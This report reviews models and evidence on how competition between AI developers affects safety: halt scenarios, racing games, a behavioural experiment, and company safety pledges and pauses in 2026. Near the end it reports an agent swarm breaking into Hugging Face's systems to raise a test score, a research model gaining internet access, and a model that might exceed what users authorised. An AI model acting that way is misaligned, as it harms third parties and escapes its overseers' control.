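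In Gan's full model, where compute grows and research accelerates, the leader can cut back even further. The follower's research runs at 13 percent of the leader's full speed at the same capability and date. Because speed depends on the square root of compute, the leader can match the follower's speed with less than 2 percent of its usual research compute, or 0.86 percent of all its compute. If it uses 0.85 percent, it finishes the takeoff period in month 47, just as the follower catches up. If it uses 0.5 percent for capability research and 25 percent for safety, the follower overtakes it after about 20 months.

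In this model, a leader that is overtaken can still reach the end of the takeoff period first. If the leader halts for 36 months while the follower keeps going, the follower passes it after 12 months, but the leader still finishes first, in month 39.6. The leader's compute grows 64-fold during the halt, and the follower has no one to learn from once it is ahead. By the model's equations, a 12-month halt delays the leader's finish by only about five months, from month 18 to about month 23, because compute growth during the halt makes research run twice as fast after the restart.

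How long a leader can halt therefore depends on which danger it is trying to avoid. A leader with these advantages could stop for years if the danger is that a rival finishes first, but for no more than 12 months if a rival could do serious harm with a temporary advantage, such as better tools for cyberattacks. The compute accumulated during a long halt is also a danger, because the leader would cover the rest of the takeoff period much faster and have less time to react at each level of capability.

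### How reliable the 12 months are

The catch-up time is very sensitive to the follower's own research. Gan keeps the lead at six months and gives the follower more compute and less diffusion. As the share of progress from diffusion falls from 81 percent to 61 and then 41 percent, the catch-up time falls from 12 months to 9.1 and then 7.6. A follower with half the leader's compute and no diffusion needs exactly six months, because it has the compute the leader had six months earlier and repeats the leader's progress at the same speed.

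If the follower has as much compute as the leader, the catch-up time drops to 4.4 months, because the follower makes the same progress with twice the compute the leader had at the time. The lead is a good estimate of the minimum catch-up time only if the follower has no more compute than the leader had at the same stage.

Gan infers the 80 percent share for diffusion from the lead and the catch-up time, which is the AI Futures Project's judgement. Citing the 80 percent as evidence that China needs 12 months would therefore be circular. The share is also very sensitive to the assumed lead. With a 12-month catch-up time, a four-month lead would imply that 94 percent of the follower's progress comes from diffusion, and an eight-month lead would imply 58 percent. A nine-month lead, the upper end of the stricter estimates of China's lag, would imply 45 percent.

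The available data on chips suggest that a catch-up time of 12 months is too long. Gan's calibration assumes that the follower does its own research as if it had 1.7 percent of the leader's compute. Epoch AI estimates that China has about a seventh of the American total. Under the square-root rule, China's own research would then run at 38 percent of the American speed, nearly three times the 13 percent implied by Gan's assumption. Interpolating between Gan's cases gives a catch-up time of about eight months.

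This comparison could be wrong in either direction, because no single Chinese developer controls the national total and the total leaves out chips rented abroad. Eight months still seems a safer assumption than 12 for a follower that pools its chips in response to an American halt.

A government could try to lengthen the catch-up time before it slows its own companies. For a six-month lead and a 12-month catch-up time, cutting either the follower's own research or the diffusion rate by 10 percent adds about 0.6 months. In the full model, slowing the follower's own research by a quarter raises the catch-up time from 12 months to 13.5, and halving the diffusion rate raises it to 14.9. Gan does not model the cost or feasibility of such measures. Even security strong enough to halve the diffusion rate would thus add about three months to a halt, which is useful but does not turn a Plan C lead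 into a Plan B one.

### When slowing down alone raises the risk

Even if the leader stays ahead, the follower's AI can also cause a catastrophe. When both countries race in Gan's model, the global risk of catastrophe is 80 percent, of which the follower's AI accounts for 13 percentage points.

The AI Futures Project proposes several ways to slow American companies, and Gan tests a version of each in which the follower keeps racing. The middle column covers the case where the first country to finish the takeoff period ends the danger from both countries, for example by using its AI to defend against the other's. The last column covers the case where the follower continues to the end of the period and remains dangerous.

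| Rule for the leader | Global risk if the first finisher ends the danger | Global risk if the follower stays dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| No slowdown | 80% | 99% |
| Halt for 12 months and move research compute to safety | 29% | 94% |
| Halt for 12 months and give all compute to customers | 71% | 96% |
| Spend 5% of compute on research and 25% on safety | 41% | 86% |
| Use only older models for AI research | 87% | 97% |
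| Keep the monthly risk below a ceiling | 97% | 99% |

Almost all of the benefit of a halt in the middle column comes from the safety research done during it. However, the simplest rule to enforce gives all compute to customers, which leaves none for that research. The AI Futures Project treats that rule as a stopgap.

In the middle column, the last two rules give worse results than an open race. When Gan ignores the follower, the rule on older models lowers the risk from the leader's own models from 75 percent to 68 percent, and the ceiling lowers it to 65 percent. But both rules slow the leader most near the end of the takeoff period, when models are most dangerous. The follower then nearly catches up at a very high level of capability, with less safety knowledge. Its share of the global risk rises from 13 points to 36 under the rule on older models and to 47 under the ceiling.

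This conflicts with the AI Futures Project's view that late slowdowns are the most valuable, because the danger is greatest then and more capable AI can help with safety research. The project considers a well-run risk ceiling the best of its options. The two sides disagree partly because Gan's ceiling stays fixed whatever the follower does, whereas the AI Futures Project would relax its ceiling if China sped up. Relaxing it could prevent much of the harm, provided the American government noticed the speedup in time.

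The best time to halt also depends on how long takeoff lasts. If it lasts 18 months, Gan finds that the leader should halt at the beginning. If it lasts 36 months, the best time is almost 15 months in, and the halt leaves a global risk of 49 percent instead of 29. Aschenbrenner's six-month delay in the middle of the process therefore makes more sense if progress is slow.

A larger uncertainty is whether the first country to finish can end the danger from the other. If it can't, a 12-month halt by the leader reduces the global risk only from 99 to 94 percent, because the follower goes on to build the same dangerous systems with weaker safety research. The risk also falls only to 94 percent if both countries race but the follower adopts half of the leader's progress on safety. If the leader halts and the follower adopts half of what the leader learns, the risk falls to 47 percent.

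## How close competition changes safety effort: models and an experiment

A leader that can slow down without losing first place may still choose not to. Economists and political scientists have modeled how developers decide how much safety to give up for speed. They disagree about how a close rival affects that decision, mostly because they make different assumptions about the prize and about what the rivals can see.

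### Safety as lead divided by enmity

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, model several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (full precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s and otherwise succeeds.

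A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the *enmity* between them. At an enmity of 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and at 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose every team knows every other team's capability, and the leader is ahead of the next team by Δ. If the follower accepts second place, it can expect (1 − e)s, where s is the leader's safety. To win, it has to cut its own safety to just below s − Δ, and it can then expect about s − Δ. It therefore has no reason to overtake as long as

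s − Δ ≤ (1 − e)s, or s ≤ Δ/e.

The leader takes as many precautions as it can without tempting the follower, so

leader's safety = lead ÷ enmity, up to a maximum of 1.

Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula, with a one-line version of this argument.

Capability and safety are on the same scale, so a lead of 1 equals the progress a developer would give up by taking full precautions. If full precautions would delay a developer by a year, the lower end of the extra time Amodei wants for safety work, a six-month lead counts as 0.5. The table shows the chance of disaster with a lead of 0.5.

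| Lead | Enmity of 1 | Enmity of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 92% | 83% |
| 3 months | 75% | 50% |
| 6 months | 50% | 0% |
| 9 months | 25% | 0% |
| 12 months | 0% | 0% |

At an enmity of 1, the leader spends exactly its lead on safety and the follower takes no precautions. At 0.5, a six-month lead lets the leader spend a year on safety, because the follower also spends six months on it. The follower does this because it would rather see its rival succeed than win with a dangerous system.

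More teams make the race more dangerous because they shrink the lead. Suppose enmity is 1 and each team's capability is drawn at random, with equal probability, from a range worth two years of progress. Going from two teams to five then cuts the average lead from eight months to four and raises the overall risk of disaster from 42 percent to 67 percent.

### When it helps to know where a rival stands

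The model's most surprising result is that the risk is lower when teams know less about capabilities, including their own. In the same two-team example, the risk is 42 percent if both capabilities are public, 33 percent if each team knows only its own, and zero if neither team knows either capability.

A team that doesn't know any team's capability, including its own, can't tell whether cutting corners on safety would win the race or only make its own victory more dangerous. If each team knows only its own capability, weak teams take the most risks, but a weak team wins only when its rivals are weak too. If all capabilities are public, a strong leader cuts corners whenever the next team is close. Public information is usually more dangerous than private information, but it can be safer when enmity between teams is low and capability matters little compared with willingness to take risks.

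Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck. The team with the higher score no longer wins for certain. Its chance of winning is

1/(1 + e^(−m × lead in score)),

where e is now the mathematical constant 2.718 and m is the *decisiveness* of the race. If one team's score is 0.2 higher, it wins 73 percent of the time when m is 5 and 98 percent of the time when m is 20. As m grows without limit, the model turns back into the one by Armstrong and colleagues.

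Less decisive races, in which luck matters more, are usually safer because cutting safety adds less to a developer's chance of winning. Luck also affects whether it is safer for capabilities to be public or private. When capabilities are public, rivals who find that they are far apart compete less, and rivals who find that they are close compete harder. In the main example of Emery-Xu and colleagues, public information is safer until the decisiveness parameter m reaches about 6, and private information is safer above that.

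Secrecy can also make a country race to close a gap that doesn't exist. In 1957 the US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States quickly built up its own. By 1961 the United States had 40 and the Soviet Union had four.

Another extension lets the loser's precautions also affect the chance of disaster, which matters for AI because the runner-up's systems can be dangerous too. This makes the race riskier, because each side gets less of the benefit of its own care and the loser is usually the less careful of the two.

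Nobody has measured how decisive the AI race is. The top benchmark score has changed hands often, so a small lead has decided little so far. That suggests that m is fairly low and that companies therefore do little harm by publishing their scores. But the developers' beliefs are what matter in the model. If they came to think that the first company to automate AI research would win everything, the same scores would give a close leader a stronger reason to cut corners.

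### Two firms that can respond to each other

The teams in these models choose their safety once. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms react to each other and can change their development speed at any time, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (a race). A safety threshold, which represents what alignment research and institutions can handle, rises at a constant speed g below 1. There is no danger while both firms stay at or below the threshold. If either goes above it, both risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

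A firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at a smaller rate β with its rival's. If the danger above the threshold is a constant hazard λ, the outcome depends on two cutoffs.

| Danger | What can last |
|---|---|
| λ below (1 − g)(α − β) | Only racing |
| λ between the cutoffs | Racing or mutual restraint |
| λ above (1 − g)α | Mutual restraint, but not an endless race |

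The lower cutoff is the hazard at which two firms do equally well whether both race or both keep to the safe speed. Racing makes each firm's profits grow faster by (1 − g)(α − β), so it is worth the risk for both if the hazard is below that amount. The upper cutoff applies to a leader whose rival will race regardless. Slowing down alone costs the leader (1 − g)α in profit growth, so it slows down only if the hazard is above that amount.

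If α is 2, β is 1 and g is 0.5, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. At a hazard of 0.9, both firms would be better off with mutual restraint, but neither can bring it about alone. In one of the paper's examples, a leader that slows down against a rival committed to racing earns 1.5 percent less than one that keeps racing. If the leader instead expects its rival to stop at the safe speed after catching up, slowing down is the better choice.

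Restraint therefore starts with the leader, which waits while the follower races to catch up. The two firms then advance together at the safe speed. In this model, two firms with no lead can be perfectly safe, which is impossible in the model by Armstrong and colleagues unless enmity is zero. Faster safety research and more patient firms make this outcome more likely. But if the firms start too far above the threshold, the leader would lose too much by waiting for safety to catch up, so it races on.

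### Hidden capabilities

At intermediate levels of danger, restraint depends on each firm's threat to race if the other speeds up. The threat is weaker if the firms can hide what they are doing. Fudenberg and Koh add a delay, L, between developing a model and deploying it, and the rival first sees the model when it is deployed. A firm that secretly races during this delay builds a lead of (1 − g)L, which its rival can never close.

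Restraint fails even without a delay if the danger is below the lower cutoff, and it can survive any delay if the danger is above the upper cutoff. Between the cutoffs, it survives only if the delay is short enough. With the values used above, the longest delay that still allows restraint is 0.61 units of time at a hazard of 0.9 and 0.09 at a hazard of 0.6. The units are arbitrary, but in relative terms, lowering the hazard by a third cuts the longest tolerable delay to about a seventh.

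This is compatible with the finding that ignorance is safer, because the information has a different use in each model. Teams that choose only once can use it only to decide whether cutting corners is worthwhile, while firms that keep responding to each other can also use it to detect when a rival breaks an informal agreement.

Fudenberg and Koh suggest that an outside evaluator working inside a company, as METR did at Anthropic, could shorten the delay. That would work only if the evaluator reported much faster than METR did, because after nearly four months a rival could learn more from the company's next release.

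### A model in which danger does not deter

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that even an extreme danger would not make rivals hold back. A simplified version shows why. Suppose that an AI causes a catastrophe with probability p whoever deploys it, that the catastrophe costs each side D, and that the first side to deploy a working AI gains V while the other gains nothing. Then

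deploying first is worth (1 − p)V − pD,

waiting while the rival deploys is worth −pD.

The difference is (1 − p)V. The harm from the catastrophe, D, cancels out, so each side prefers to deploy first however large D is. Tan concludes that a disaster short of extinction would not stop the race either, because the prize would remain. In this model, the remedies are making whoever deploys an unsafe system liable for the damage, or sharing the prize.

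Tan's result holds only if the runner-up gets almost nothing, the rival will go ahead even if the developer holds back, and waiting doesn't make a catastrophe less likely. Fudenberg and Koh instead assume that both firms earn money, that a rival may hold back if the other firm does, and that slower development is safer. Their assumptions seem more realistic for competing companies that all sell AI today. Tan's fit better if developers believe that the first superintelligence will decide everything and that a rival is about to build it.

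### How much of the race comes from the prize

Gan distinguishes two reasons why companies might develop AI faster than is good for them as a group. The first is that they compete for a prize, and the second is that each considers only its own loss from a catastrophe that would ruin them all.

The model has three equal companies and the same takeoff period as the model of a halted leader. Each company chooses what share of its computing power to devote to capability research, while the safety share stays at 5 percent. A catastrophe at any company destroys what all three have at stake. If they avoid one, a single company wins a prize worth as much as everything else the three have at stake combined. Arriving earlier improves a company's odds of winning, and arriving one year before a rival multiplies them by 2.5.

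| Case | Share of compute for research | Takeoff period | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three companies, but speed doesn't affect the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| One common rule for all three | 0.06% | 69 months | 5.8% |
| Best common rule that adds at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Two companies race | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
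| Four or five companies race | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |

The 18 months and the 75 percent are the same illustrative inputs as before, not findings. Gan set the strength of the contest so that three companies would choose that speed. The common rule is the research share that is best for the companies jointly, so it leaves out the harm a catastrophe would do to everyone else.

The companies delay another month only if doing so lowers the total hazard by enough. Under a common rule, a cut of 0.25 percentage points is enough. If each company counts only its own loss, the threshold triples to 0.75 points. Competition for the prize raises it by a further 7.5 points, to about 8.3.

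In Gan's model, the race comes partly from the prize and partly from companies not counting the full damage from their own research. These causes amplify each other, so the prize's share depends on which cause is removed first. Removing the prize first lowers the risk from 75 to 12 percent, which is 91 percent of the improvement that a common rule achieves. If each company first has to count the full damage from its own research, the risk falls to 33 percent, and removing the prize after that accounts for only 39 percent of the improvement. The average of the two orders is 65 percent. When Gan repeats the exercise with a 25 percent risk at full speed instead of 75, the average falls to 44 percent, so the prize's share also depends on how dangerous one thinks AI is.

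### More companies, one company's restraint, and openness

Going from two companies to three raises the risk from 53 to 75 percent. In this comparison, Gan holds the total danger at a given speed fixed, so the increase comes entirely from the companies' behaviour. If each new company adds its own danger, the companies may race less hard as their number grows, but the total risk still rises in every case tested, up to five companies. This agrees with Armstrong and colleagues' finding that fewer rivals are usually safer.

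A company that slows down alone reduces the risk much less than a common rule would. If one of the three companies cuts its research share to the level set by the common rule, its rivals cut theirs only from 50 to 35 percent. The risk falls to 57 percent, a drop about a quarter as large as the one from a rule that binds all three.

Complete openness works as well as the common rule in this model. If every company published its capability findings immediately, all of them would work from one shared frontier and nobody could get ahead. Each company would also bear all the danger its research added, because its own frontier would move with everyone else's. Actual open releases are much less complete, because companies publish late and keep some research private. This brings back part of the contest, and foreign rivals can read what the companies do publish. Openness about how to build a model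 also differs from openness about how capable it is, since a rival can use a benchmark score to see how far behind it is but not to catch up.

### Why safety audits alone would not slow the race

In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement from September 2026, six companies promised internal safety controls and outside audits but accepted no limit on development speed. Gan expects the accord to leave the race as fast as before or make it faster, because arriving early still brings the same advantage and better safety makes hurrying less dangerous.

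Suppose audits lead every company to raise its safety share from 5 to 25 percent. Racing companies respond by raising their research share from 50 to 75 percent, and the risk falls from 75 to 53.6 percent. With the same safety share and a common rule on research, the risk would be 4.1 percent. Suppose instead that audits make safety research 25 percent more productive. The risk would fall to 63 percent if the companies kept to their old speed, but they speed up, and it falls only to 66 percent.

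A drop from 75 to 53.6 percent is still a large benefit, and the model probably exaggerates how much of that benefit the companies undo. They earn nothing from serving customers in this model, so when 25 percent of their compute goes to safety, they put all the rest into research. Real companies need revenue to pay for their chips. The model also leaves out the possibility that an audit could stop a dangerous AI system before anyone uses it. The argument is convincing on the narrower point that an audit doesn't reduce what a company gains by arriving first.

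In the calibrated model, if the takeoff period lasts less than about 13 months or the risk at full speed is below about 12 percent, the companies do not choose to spend half their compute on research, however strong the contest is.

### What 338 people did in a simulated race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested whether people behave as such models predict. They recruited 471 people through Prolific, an online platform for research participants. The main analysis, posted in July 2026, covers 2,888 decisions by 338 of them.

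Each participant played a company racing against one other. In every round, both chose Safe or Unsafe development at the same time. Safe moved a player forward by one step and Unsafe by 1.5. Unsafe also paid more in the round itself:

| | Opponent plays Safe | Opponent plays Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Play Safe** | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| **Play Unsafe** | 2.4 | 2.0 |

A race lasted at least five rounds, and each round from the fifth onwards had a 20 percent chance of being the last. The player who had moved further won 100 units, worth £2. But the winner, and only the winner, could suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had played Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the group. With a maximum of 60 percent, a winner who had played Unsafe half the time had a 30 percent chance of a setback.

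The researchers' two main preregistered predictions both failed. They expected participants to play Unsafe less often when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, but both groups played Unsafe about 56 percent of the time. They also expected participants' general taste for risk to affect their choices, and it did not. In a group added later, with a maximum risk of 10 percent, participants played Unsafe 64 percent of the time.

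The result in the title comes from a later, exploratory analysis. The clearest pattern in that analysis is that participants imitated their opponents. The odds that a participant would play Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high when the opponent had just played Unsafe as when the opponent had just played Safe. Someone who chose Unsafe half the time after a Safe move would choose it about 65 percent of the time after an Unsafe one.

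The evidence on falling behind is weaker. If both players had just played Safe, being one step further behind multiplied the odds of Unsafe play by about 1.3, which would raise a 50 percent chance to 57 percent. This result is barely statistically significant by the usual standard (p = 0.048), and it is not significant when the analysis leaves out each player's first move. Both players had played Safe in only a minority of rounds. If the participant had just played Unsafe, the estimates suggest that being further behind made them slightly less likely to do it again. A simpler analysis that ignores the previous moves' effect on race position finds no clear effect of position. The paper's title therefore claims more than the data support.

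The imitation result is the more useful one for companies because it suggests that a developer's safety choices, whether cautious or risky, can spread to its rivals. Restraint also works this way in Fudenberg and Koh's analysis. The size of the effect doesn't carry over to companies, because the participants were individuals playing for a few pounds, with no investors, regulators or safety staff, and a setback hurt only the player who caused it. Every group faced the same amount of competition, so the experiment can't show whether closer competition makes people less careful. And it doesn't prove that an opponent's move caused the reply, because every choice also depended on the whole history of the race.

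Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had seven AI models play the game in place of people, with up to five players in a race. Adding players made some models more cautious and others less cautious. Models could also state the rules correctly and still fail to keep track of the race, so these models' choices are a poor guide to the effect of more rivals.

### Whether a narrower lead always means less safety

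In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a shorter lead reduces safety effort if all teams know each other's capabilities and the lead is too short for full precautions. Other models give different results.

The companies in Gan's model start level, but the prize formula also shows how a lead would affect them. Arriving a month earlier raises a company's expected payoff by 2.5 percent if all three are level, and by 2.1 percent if it is a year ahead. The incentive to hurry is therefore strongest when the companies are level, but a one-year lead weakens it only slightly.

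Hostility between states can reverse the effect. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) find that a moderately hostile follower doesn't use a risky technology until it has caught up. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, an earlier version found that a wider gap lowers the risk between mild rivals but raises it between bitter ones. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) study pacts in which the leader shares other discoveries if the follower gives up a dangerous one. When the prize is large, such pacts can prevent a race only if the gap is in a middle range.

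Competition can even improve safety when a product's buyers benefit from that safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models an AI developer that supplies several competing firms. Competition generally makes those firms invest more in safety than would be best for the industry's profits. The developer may invest too little, because others get part of the benefit. The model covers harms such as toxic output, misinformation and misuse, so it offers little evidence about a catastrophe that would hit customers and non-customers alike.

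| Model | Effect of a narrower lead | Assumptions that matter most |
|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | Less safety | One choice, known capabilities, and the highest score always wins |
| Emery-Xu and colleagues | Less safety if both sides know they are close, but a smaller effect when luck matters more | One choice, and luck affects who wins |
| Fudenberg and Koh | Either racing or restraint, even between equals | Firms watch and respond to each other, both earn money, and a disaster ruins both |
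| Gan | A slightly stronger reason to race | Fixed research shares, and an early arrival improves the odds of a prize |
| Stafford and colleagues | Depends on hostility | States decide whether to use a technology before they know how to make it safe |

The situation that Fudenberg and Koh describe most closely matches that of the leading AI companies, which release models every few months, watch each other closely and all earn money. A close rival need not make these companies careless if they think the danger is serious and can see what the others are doing. This argument weakens as companies keep more of their best models internal. It also weakens if they expect one winner to take everything, which is closer to the one-shot race.

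In that one-shot race, only the lead over the closest rival matters, and for the top American companies that rival is another American company. If a common rule removed the domestic race, their lead of six to nine months over China would matter instead. If full precautions delay development by a year and enmity is 1, the formula then gives a 25 to 50 percent chance of disaster, instead of nearly 100 percent.

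## What AI companies promise to do when rivals are close

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all published rules for how they will behave if a rival catches up or moves ahead. Some of these rules would make the company more careful when a rival is close, and others would let it be less careful.

### The promise to stop competing

OpenAI's 2018 Charter contains the most drastic of these promises. OpenAI worried that late-stage work on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work, would become a race with no time for adequate precautions. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to AGI first, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". It left the details to case-by-case agreements, but said a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years.

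OpenAI's promise to assist a rival that is close to AGI suits a race with one clear leader. When the best companies are only months apart and a rival has an even chance of reaching AGI within two years, OpenAI probably has about the same chance, so it would be hard to say which of them should assist the other.

In April 2026 OpenAI issued new principles that no longer include the promise, according to Euronews (2026), although the Charter stayed on the company's website. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had written that month that AGI has a "ring of power" quality that "makes people do crazy things". His answer was that nobody should have the ring. On that view, putting OpenAI's staff and chips behind a single leading project would create a new danger.

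### Safeguards that depend on rivals

Each of the three companies also has a safety framework, a published policy on which dangerous abilities it tests for and which safeguards it requires before it goes ahead with a model. Since April 2025, OpenAI has reserved the right to relax its policy, the Preparedness Framework, if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards: "we may adjust our requirements". OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment and judge that it did not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards "at a level more protective".

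OpenAI would make all of these judgements itself. The trigger is a release, so a dangerous model that a rival uses only in-house would not count. In May 2026 the company published a separate framework for complying with Californian and European law (OpenAI, 2026), which left the Preparedness Framework as the foundation. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that in August the company announced it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework.

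Google DeepMind took a similar position in the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework. It presented its safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and warned that its own use of them might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

Anthropic changed its policy the most in 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) repeated the company's 2023 commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards, but allowed Anthropic to lower its requirements if another developer passed the same danger threshold without equivalent protection. On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0, which separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic writes of the industry-wide recommendations that "we cannot commit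 to following them unilaterally".

A company's recommendations for the industry can differ greatly from its own plans. For AI that automates research, Anthropic recommends that the industry have security of roughly RAND's level SL4, enough to stop the routine operations of capable states. Anthropic itself plans to complete ambitious security research projects, log all critical AI development work inside the company and publish reports on the risks.

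Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, has an appendix of promises that depend on competitors. The first two apply once Anthropic has, or is about to have, a "highly capable" model. The last row of the table describes the case that the three promises do not cover.

| Where the rivals stand | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence that none will soon have such a model | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
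| Strong evidence that all who have one, or soon will, can make that argument | To match or exceed their precautions, and to delay if necessary |
| One has a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |
| Some are close, and at least one can't show that it is careful | No duty to delay, though Anthropic "would strongly consider" a pause |

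The last row describes a close race with one careless competitor, the situation people worry about most. Anthropic may soon have to decide which row it is in. A model counts as highly capable if it could replace all of the company's researchers at no more than five times their cost, or if AI has plausibly doubled the pace of progress and looks likely to raise it further. METR's estimate for Anthropic in October was 1.9 times the earlier pace. But Anthropic had no measurable lead over OpenAI that summer, so the first row's conditions would be hard to meet.

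The appendix does not define "soon" or "significant lead" in months. If "soon" means three months, Anthropic may have to consider only OpenAI. If it means nine months, Anthropic also has to consider Google and several Chinese developers.

### Strict and conditional promises

Anthropic defends the change as a response to a collective action problem. It argues that if one company stops to add safeguards while the others carry on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research on the best models. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead" (quoted in PC Gamer).

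The argument is strongest when the pause would be long and the rival is reckless. It is weaker for a delay of a few weeks, because a leading company can probably make up that time. Anthropic also accepted that the situation it described had not yet arisen, which means it gave up a strict promise because of a forecast.

A conditional promise has the opposite weakness, since every company can wait for the others. How serious this is depends on where the companies start. Under OpenAI's clause, safeguards are strong by default and may be weakened if a rival releases a dangerous system, so they would stay in place if every company adopted the clause and followed it. Anthropic's promise to match its rivals applies only if there is strong evidence that all of them are careful. If every company made that promise, each could wait for evidence that nobody had yet produced.

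The condition becomes harder to meet as the number of close rivals grows, because all of them must show that their safeguards are strong. If each rival independently has an 80 percent chance of doing so, the condition holds 80 percent of the time with one close rival, 64 percent with two, and 33 percent with five. A shorter lead brings more companies within range, so this kind of promise is least likely to bind in the closest races.

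Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many close observers think Anthropic broke its word, and that some now consider all such promises by AI companies worthless. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* raises the concern that other developers will use the policy change as an excuse. That would also make Anthropic's matching promise less useful, because it depends on rivals believing that restraint will be reciprocated.

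### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI stopped some of its training twice in 2026 because of its own models' behaviour and abilities, while its rivals carried on. It did not invoke a rule about competitors either time.

Earlier that summer, a swarm of agents running on an unreleased OpenAI model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to improve their score on a cybersecurity test. Altman said the breach forced OpenAI to pause training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August, also raised concern about early evidence that the company's upcoming Astra model might have reached the "Critical" level for cyber abilities in the Preparedness Framework.

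OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. During the pause, it strengthened its research environments, tested them by attacking them, and expanded its monitoring. After the two weeks, it kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it tested the safeguards on smaller runs, according to the statement quoted in Constellation Research's *OpenAI*.

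Anthropic did not follow OpenAI. A few days earlier, it had concluded that its most capable models needed no pause as long as it kept to the safeguards in a 186-page risk report. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) calls this a role reversal because Anthropic had publicly been the more cautious company.

The second pause ran from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI halted both training and evaluation of its most capable models, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk*. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can cut off a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. During the pause OpenAI also held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra. The model had become more persistent at completing tasks, but the company was not satisfied that it would do only what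 users had authorised. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*).

Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, later wrote in the company's *People must remain in control of the future* that the September pause came "at a real competitive cost", but they gave no figure. It would be hard to estimate one from public data because the likely loss is smaller than the error range on a single model's score, which is about six points on Epoch AI's index. The two pauses add up to about 25 days. At the frontier's average pace of 14 points a year, that is one point of progress, or two if research now moves twice as fast. The delay to the largest run may have set OpenAI back more than the pauses did, but the company hasn't said how long that delay lasted.

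The pauses are good evidence that a company in a close race can stop for weeks without a deal. They don't show whether a company would stop for six months, or whether it would stop at all if it had no embarrassing incident to explain.

### From the employees' statement to Amodei's plan

In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". The AI Daily Brief reports that it had more than 1,100 signatories, including Dario Amodei and several chief scientists and co-founders. The signatories wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools" to deliberately slow the whole frontier, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools. They did not yet ask for a slowdown. Fortune (2026) calls the wording careful and slightly vague, and suggests that the signatories had the political setting in mind,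 as the Trump administration had just spent two months restricting frontier models with few published rules.

Pressure grew over the next few weeks. On 4 September, the lawmakers who wrote three state AI safety laws called on the companies to work together, in a letter released by the New York State Assembly (2026). Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier" on 12 September. Puel (2026) points out in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l'IA (texte intégral)* that in January Amodei had still thought a slowdown impossible because autocracies would carry on.

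Amodei says he changed course because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because the attack on Hugging Face had shown what a badly aligned swarm of agents would do. He fears that within six to twelve months a similar swarm could take over the whole internet with a network of hijacked computers, causing perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

His plan has three steps, which need not happen in order:

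- Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. They check that the company keeps its safety promises, report incidents and examine how it trains its models. Banks already work with embedded supervisors in some countries. Anthropic committed to this step alone.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from their governments.
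- The United States and other democracies seek an agreement with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify one.

The first step matters most for the conditional promises. Anthropic's duty to match its rivals depends on strong evidence about their safeguards, which it can't collect itself. Evaluators inside every company could supply that evidence, but evaluators inside Anthropic alone would only inform its rivals about Anthropic. Five other companies have since accepted outside audits in the White House Accord.

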